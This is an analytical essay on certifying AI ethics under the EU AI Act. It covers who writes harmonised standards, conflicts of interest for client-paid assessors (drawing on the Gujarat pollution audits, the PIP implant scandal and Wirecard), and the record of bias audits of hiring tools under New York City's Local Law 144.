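Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known version of the legitimacy objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making by writing the standards. The European Parliament can't veto a standard. It can object after the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

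The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts.

It is harder to find out whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission has no official figures but cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right if some independents are consultants,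 who may have technology companies as clients. Some experts may also not have answered the questionnaire.

The Commission considers industry's large role reasonable because drafting requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the results. It has a point about knowledge, since the Commission's officials at the Copenhagen meeting blamed the long delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and a committee without industry would have even less.

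EU law also gives a place in standard-setting to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Each organisation's grant has to cover its work on standards of every kind.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €1.37 million |
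| ETUC | Trade unions | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups | €366,000 |
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly follows the work from outside the technical discussions | €833,000 |

Other groups take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Such groups can have real influence. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, on quality management, in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to it from the beginning.

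But the national standards bodies hold the final vote, and ANEC and ETUC have none. Participation also takes a lot of time, and a trade union with only one expert can't cover simultaneous meetings. Gornet interviewed members of JTC 21 and found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money.

### What outsiders can find out

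Outsiders can comment on a draft when CEN and CENELEC put it out for public enquiry, but by then the drafters have usually settled the main choices. The organisations don't publish minutes or a list of participants with their employers, so the public has no record of who argued for what. Even on the committee's internal platform, the only affiliation shown for an expert is the national standards body that appointed them.

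In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended the process by noting that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. Under the same code, experts who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without those participants' consent.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice make this secrecy harder to defend. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock that swelled under a youth centre in Dublin and cracked the building. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court agreed because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. It based this on the Commission's role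 in initiating, managing and monitoring the drafting.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel, and the Commission refused because of copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court ruled that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

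Neither judgment makes it unlawful for private bodies to write AI standards. If anything, *James Elliott* suggests the arrangement is acceptable if the Commission supervises it properly. But an older line of cases, beginning with *Meroni* in 1958, forbids EU institutions to give private bodies wide discretion. Deciding how much inequality a hiring tool may produce seems to involve much more discretion than deciding how much sulphur crushed rock may contain.

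The judgments also leave open whether people have a right to see how a standard was developed. The European Commission argues that *Public.Resource.Org* gives them no such right, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. It adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On this reading, people can comment during the public enquiry but otherwise get access to the rules only once it is too late to influence them.

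### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission answered in February 2026 that those rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and therefore everyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to copying the rules in full, but publishing the names of the experts' employers wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission also said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and that it will check every finished standard before citing it.

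European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho read *Public.Resource.Org* more cautiously than the Commission did. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and that it is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. She announced the decision two days later in *Commission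 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions don't bind the Commission. Its detailed reply in the case dates from nine months before the decision.

The Commission proposed a new law on standardisation in October 2026. It would strengthen the duty to involve civil society, academia and public authorities, and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Standards bodies would also have to publish a list of everyone who helps develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies. This would meet one of the campaigners' main demands, but probably too late for the first AI standards, because Parliament and the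 Council still have to agree on the law.

### Public rules instead of private standards

More openness would help people see who made a choice, but it wouldn't give that person a mandate. The Commission could make the choice instead. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications in certain cases, for example if the harmonised standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. Representatives of the member states vote on them. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard.

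The Commission has been reluctant to adopt common specifications for AI. In February 2026 it wasn't planning any, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants common specifications to remain a last resort and warns that they could fragment the system. That worry is reasonable for technical detail, which standards bodies know better than officials do, but less convincing for the few openly political questions, such as the lowest acceptable ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates. American federal agencies published such a ratio for hiring, the four-fifths rule, in 1978.

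ANEC, which sits in JTC 21 and has seen the problem first-hand, similarly argues in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that standards should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. It also argues that the Commission should keep final responsibility for the standards' compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The legitimacy objection is therefore strong as an argument about who should set ethical thresholds, but not as an argument against certifying ethics at all. A certifier has much more legitimacy when it applies a threshold chosen by a public authority than when it applies one chosen by a committee whose members' employers the public can't look up.

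### Audits as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after auditing had spread rapidly through British hospitals, universities and local government. He argued that auditors often can't check what people care about, such as good teaching, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations then produce the records that auditors need, and people feel reassured. When auditors miss a disaster, the usual response is to demand more audits.

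AI ethics is vulnerable to this because it is easier to check that a company has a bias policy than to find out whether its tool is biased.

A certificate of decent working conditions can be badly wrong. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard that covers health and safety as well as child labour and working hours. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but an inspector can still see a barred window much more easily than bias in a ranking model.

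Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that mainly improve a company's image or keep regulation away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it in 2019 to the EU guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write. He complained that the group writing them had dropped its "red lines", including a ban on social scoring, under pressure from industry. However, the AI Act drew on the group's work and did ban social scoring, which complicates his example. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and found that organisations use them for communication and influence.

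Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu extended the idea to audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They warned that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance and make a harmful system look legitimate. They wanted audits to be better defined, with rules on who conducts them and what they examine, and did not conclude that audits should stop.

A poor certificate can do more harm than none if people rely on it. Suppose 30 of 100 hiring tools are biased, and employers who test the tools themselves would discover 20 of those 30, leaving 10 in use. A certifier examines all 100 and rejects 10 of the biased ones. If employers trust the certificate and stop testing, 20 biased tools stay in use instead of 10. If the employers would never have tested, the certifier has reduced the number from 30 to 20.

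This is why the audit-ritual objection is the only one of the three that could justify having no certificates. The other two have to be weighed against what would happen without certification. The hiring company would still have to choose a measure of fairness and a threshold, with no more democratic mandate than JTC 21 and even less reason to explain its choice. Courts could correct the worst results, but only after a rejected applicant had found enough evidence to sue. To justify rejecting certification entirely, a critic would have to show that certifiers of AI systems find few real faults, and that the people who rely on their certificates would be more careful without them.

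## Whether assessors paid by their clients report honestly

A certifier that refuses to pass a hiring tool may lose the client. Suppose the client pays €18,000 for a first assessment and would pay €9,000 a year for four years of surveillance. If the certifier refuses the certificate and the client goes elsewhere, the certifier loses €36,000 in surveillance fees. If it also expected to sell the client €100,000 of advice on data and testing, it loses €136,000.

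Suppose also that an undeserved certificate has a one in twenty chance of being discovered. Leniency then pays unless discovery would cost the certifier more than €720,000, or €2.7 million if it also sells advice. If someone reliably retested one certified tool in five, those figures would drop to €180,000 and €680,000. Many certifiers would be honest anyway, but a reputation for leniency also attracts new clients.

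Some evidence that being paid by clients can bias assessors comes from credit rating agencies, many of which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The two agencies may have differed in other ways, though, so the paper's own randomised experiment is much better evidence.

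### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the system Duflo and colleagues studied, the factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

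The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
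3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system. They found that 55.7% of readings were within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported 84.5%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

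The reform cut false passes from 29% of readings to about 5%. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more violations at the factories under the reformed system, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The drop was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories. Part of it comes from a few extremely high readings in the unreformed group, and when Duflo and colleagues capped those, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

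The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the others.

### Which part of the reform worked

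Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still gain business by being lenient, even with some backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and make up the numbers as before, or take a side payment from the factory.

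They have some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group, although the factories were probably getting cleaner. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed then could have contributed to the rise.

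Copying only one part may therefore not work. When the European Commission appoints a notified body under Article 75(1e) of the AI Act, the provider still pays and nobody has to repeat the tests.

### How far the result applies to AI

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that the same auditor will report differently under different incentives, but its exact numbers probably won't carry over to AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

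The colleges could expose a false reading because everyone measured the same chemicals by the same method. Two assessors who choose different measures of fairness can honestly disagree about the hiring tool. Backchecks on fairness therefore need a standard that specifies the measure and the test data. With that standard, backchecks might even be easier than in Gujarat, because pollution varies from day to day but an assessor can rerun the same version of a program.

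Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, but far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI model. An assessor may also need months to understand a complicated system, so changing assessors every year would waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive.

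A flat fee would also have to vary with the size of the job. A fee that covers assessing a simple ranking tool would be too low for a system with dozens of connected models, and would tempt the assessor to skip tests.

European certifiers may also have more to lose than a small audit firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can do more to keep reporting reliable in a market with a few large firms, but point out that it failed to do so in some very concentrated American markets. The history of medical devices in Europe isn't very reassuring either.

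### Breast implants filled with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with its own cheap silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, as its notified body to audit its quality system. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The fraud came out after the French medicines agency inspected PIP in March 2010.

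PIP hid its own unapproved gel during the certifiers' annual visits, but it couldn't so easily hide how little approved gel it had bought. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), a French appeal court, found that for several years these purchases had obviously not matched the number of implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read the delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, the answer had four parts:

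- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations.
- Its role is to protect the people who end up with the device.
- National law decides when it has to compensate them.

The Court left the question of whether TÜV was responsible to the national courts, though DW reported the judgment as a ruling that it was not. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later.

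French courts disagreed for ten years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned the judgment. In 2021 the appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found against TÜV, while the one in Versailles found in its favour. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), ruled that TÜV could be at fault for not making an unannounced visit, even though EU law imposed no general duty to make one. The gel volumes that the auditors could see were too small for PIP's production, and in 2004 they were zero, which the court considered a warning sign that justified a visit. The court overturned part of the judgment under appeal, but Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that it confirmed TÜV's liability for good, 13 years after the fraud came out.

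The PIP case is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the Gujarat study. The French courts blamed TÜV for a lack of vigilance, which can come from carelessness rather than a wish to please the client. Still, a certifier paid by its client has little financial reason to be vigilant, since a surprise visit costs money and may annoy the client.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted two months after the *Schmitt* ruling, now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The European Commission's text of Annex VII to the AI Act doesn't mention unannounced audits. A company selling hiring software could swap versions much more easily than PIP could hide barrels of gel. If it knew the date of the audit, it could show the auditor a carefully balanced version of the tool and give customers another. An auditor who quietly tested the tool through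 a customer's account would have a better chance of noticing the difference.

### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012, reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the medical journal BMJ invented a metal hip implant, based on a device that had been recalled worldwide, and tried to get it approved for sale in Europe. They stated in their dossier that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, according to Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices*. Posing as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer, they presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

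The hip won provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one notified body said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. That body also charged a different fee depending on whether the product passed.

Some of the bodies also sold help to manufacturers. Fierce Biotech reports in *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* that the Telegraph accused them of advising on how to present products made elsewhere as locally manufactured. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes searching for a certificate and finding an organisation in a Seoul office block that was offering to certify products for European patients.

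The investigation doesn't show how common leniency was. A notified body that gave provisional approval might still have found the problem before issuing a certificate. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, because a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU. The hip could therefore have reached patients even if 12 of the 14 bodies had been strict.

The AI Act makes this kind of shopping somewhat harder, because a provider can't submit the same application to two notified bodies at once, and notified bodies have to tell each other about refusals. But the reporters were asking for quotations, and the Act doesn't stop a provider from requesting them from ten notified bodies and then applying to the most accommodating one.

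### What financial auditing has tried

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and legislators have spent more than twenty years trying to limit the harm this causes. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can investigate and fine auditors.

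According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator also argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress only required audit firms to change the lead partners every five years. The EU went further in 2014. Listed companies, banks and insurers there must normally change audit firms after ten years, and auditors may not sell them certain non-audit services. Fees for permitted non-audit services can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee.

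Rotating auditors is supposed to help because an auditor who must leave soon has less future income to protect, and a new one may notice problems the last one missed. But new auditors know less about the company. Gujarat already had a three-year limit for audit firms when Duflo and colleagues found the false readings, so rotation can't do much if the client also picks the next auditor.

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020 was a hard test of the European reforms. Wirecard had disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given it clean audits, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). EY had audited the company for about a decade, so the new rules had not yet forced Wirecard to change auditors. But the limits on consulting had been in force since June 2016,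 and Germany had a new public oversight body, APAS.

In April 2023, APAS found that EY had breached its duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, but let it renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. EY blamed a sophisticated global fraud. The case shows that an auditor can miss a very large fraud even when every reform except forced rotation is in place. One case can't show that the reforms failed overall, since nobody knows how many frauds they prevented.

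A special audit by KPMG helped expose Wirecard. The company hired KPMG, another large firm, after the Financial Times had reported suspicious accounts. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of the revenue. Wirecard had chosen and paid KPMG too, so an assessor paid by its client can report bad news. But KPMG had a narrow question to answer, investors were waiting for the result, and it had no clean audit opinions of its own on Wirecard to defend.

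Public oversight bodies can also punish weak work before it leads to a disaster. The Financial Reporting Council's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle* (2026) describes a British case from July 2026 over a company's 2021 accounts. The regulator fined EY £1,197,000, partly because the auditors hadn't sufficiently challenged management's assumptions about whether the company could stay in business. The regulator did not question whether the accounts were true and fair. An oversight body for AI assessors could likewise penalise an assessor that accepted, without testing it, a hiring company's claim that its training data represented Spanish nurses, even if the tool turned out to be fair.

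### What Article 31 requires and leaves out

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the AI Act's independence rules for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other business with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems. They also may not offer consultancy that could conflict with their independence. The body must have documented procedures to protect its impartiality.

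The ban on consultancy covers the €100,000 of advice in the example at the start of this section. But it doesn't expressly extend to sister companies, so one part of a large group might advise a provider while another part assesses it. A supervisor could object under the general duty of impartiality, but would have to argue that the arrangement breaches it.

Article 31 is weaker on pay than the EU's own model rules for notified bodies, which legislators can copy into new product laws. Those rules, in *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), forbid making the pay of managers and assessors depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. They also require assessors to be free from financial inducements that could influence their judgement. Article 31 contains neither rule, although paying an assessor a bonus for every certificate would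 be hard to reconcile with its general duty of impartiality. The EU's model rule on pay also appears in British law, in *The Measuring Instruments Regulations 2016* (2016), which applies it to bodies that check measuring instruments.

Adding the missing rules would be easy but wouldn't achieve much alone. Medical device law already barred linking pay to results in 2012, but the notified body still varied its fee for the fictitious hip that year. Even if assessors earn a fixed salary, their employer still makes more money by keeping its clients.

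The table compares Article 31 and the related rules in the AI Act with the safeguards used elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on advising clients | Financial auditing, EU product law | Yes |
| Public supervision of assessors | Financial auditing, EU product law | Yes, by national authorities |
| Staff pay independent of results | EU model rules | No explicit rule |
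| Someone other than the client chooses the assessor | Gujarat experiment | Only for some systems under the AI Office |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | Gujarat experiment | No |
| Random repeat tests by another assessor | Gujarat experiment | No |
| Rotation | Financial auditing, medical devices | No |
| Compulsory unannounced visits | Medical devices | No |

Other laws add safeguards for some AI systems. The maker of the stroke-detection software can expect unannounced visits if a notified body audits its quality system under medical device law, and the same lead auditor generally can't audit it for more than three years in a row. A face-recognition company is subject only to the AI Act's rules. If the hiring company voluntarily buys a fairness certificate, Article 31 doesn't apply to the certifier.

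Repeat tests may be the easiest of the missing safeguards to introduce, because providers could still choose and pay their assessors as they do now. Market surveillance authorities could retest a random sample of certified systems and tell the national supervisors which assessors had certified the ones that failed. They might need more inspectors, but they wouldn't have to retest every system, since in Gujarat a one in five chance of a second measurement was part of a package that removed most of the false reports.

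## What outside audits of AI systems have found and changed

New York City has required outside audits of hiring tools since July 2023. Employers choose and pay the auditors, so the city is a good place to see how that arrangement works for AI.

### Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, such as Black women, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city was the first jurisdiction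 to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

An employer whose tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women would have to publish a ratio of 0.70. It could keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. But a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination rules, so publishing it would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

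The required calculations do not cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The employer decides whether the law applies. Under the city's 2023 rules, it applies only if recruiters rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers buy the same tool but give its score different weights, only one of them may need an audit.

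### Few published audits, nearly all favourable

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the searches had missed.

Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

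The other 95% of employers may not have broken the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University's graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

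The published audits contained 386 ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors had left out about a fifth of the possible ratios because the groups were too small. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

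The published ratios are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. An employer that hides a bad result risks at most $547,500 a year in fines if the city counts one violation a day, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

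Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who reported false pollution readings, New York's auditors may be measuring honestly while employers keep the bad results to themselves. Random repeat tests wouldn't solve that problem, but requiring every audit to be sent to a public register might, if the city could also find out which employers use these tools.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, mostly waited for complaints. Its head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and hadn't received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

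In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

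The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has confirmed all 17, and Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits. Still, DLA Piper reports that the department didn't use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

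The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check that employers renew their audits every year and to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to investigate all 17 potential violations or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers to investigate, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement.

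The department has since become more active generally. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in 2026, and the city's mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. More inspectors should help, but to prove a breach under the 2023 definition, they would have to find out how much weight recruiters gave to a score, which they can't learn from an employer's website.

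### HireVue, pymetrics and the choice of scope

Two earlier audits in the same industry show how much depends on what the client and auditor agree to examine. HireVue sells software for assessing job applicants, including through recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and said its assessments "work as advertised" with regard to fairness and bias. ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought the result covered everything HireVue sold.

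The audit of pymetrics went deeper into the technology. Applicants to a pymetrics client play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model then recommends them or doesn't. Researchers from Northeastern University examined the process with funding from pymetrics and published their findings in 2021 with some of the company's staff. They inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Davis, Martin and Moon note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) that the researchers restricted the audit to one product because they couldn't get the access they needed for others.

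Five years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied how pymetrics's models had affected real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the research.

Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above 0.8 and agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of the 772 positions with enough data on them, even after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

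Pooling employers' data can hide such differences completely. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women at a bank, and 36 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at a hospital. At each employer, the tool shortlists one sex at 0.6 times the rate of the other. In the pooled data, it shortlists 96 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

An auditor who followed New York's instructions could make this mistake. The city lets a vendor collect data from several employers for one audit, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that its official example seems to merge all the data. They recommend measuring each position separately, which is also how American guidelines on employment discrimination work.

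The 2021 audit may still be correct. It covered what pymetrics did during training, and a model that meets a constraint on training data can treat a new group of applicants differently. The later study also has limits. About 60% of applicants gave no information on race, the researchers don't know whom employers hired, and adverse impact isn't necessarily illegal.

Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that an auditor working for a single employer could not detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict if employers had decided independently. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and different employers' models often evaluated the same results similarly.

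### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors of algorithms often can't get the data they want, and they disagree about which measure of fairness fits a given case, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). These problems are connected because some measures need data that others don't. For example, to compare shortlisting rates for qualified men and women, an auditor has to know who was qualified.

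The table sets out which claims about the hiring tool each kind of access could support.

| Access | A claim the auditor could support | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | In this test, the tool shortlisted women at 70% of the men's rate | Why it did so, and how it treats applicants unlike those in the test |
| Internal workings | The tool marks people down for career gaps, and more women pass if it ignores them | Whether employers use the same version and settings |
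| Training data | Most of the examples of good employees were men | Whether the finished model learned to prefer men |
| Company records | The company knew about the gap in March and released the tool in April | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Employers' hiring results | Women who applied to this employer got fewer interviews | Whether the tool or the recruiters caused the difference |

An auditor in New York may have even less access than the first row describes. The city's guidance describes a vendor handing over historical data on which applicants its tool selected. The auditor can do the required arithmetic without running the tool, but has to trust that the vendor supplied the right records. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run a company that developed software for these audits, discuss the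 reliability of the data as one of the law's practical problems.

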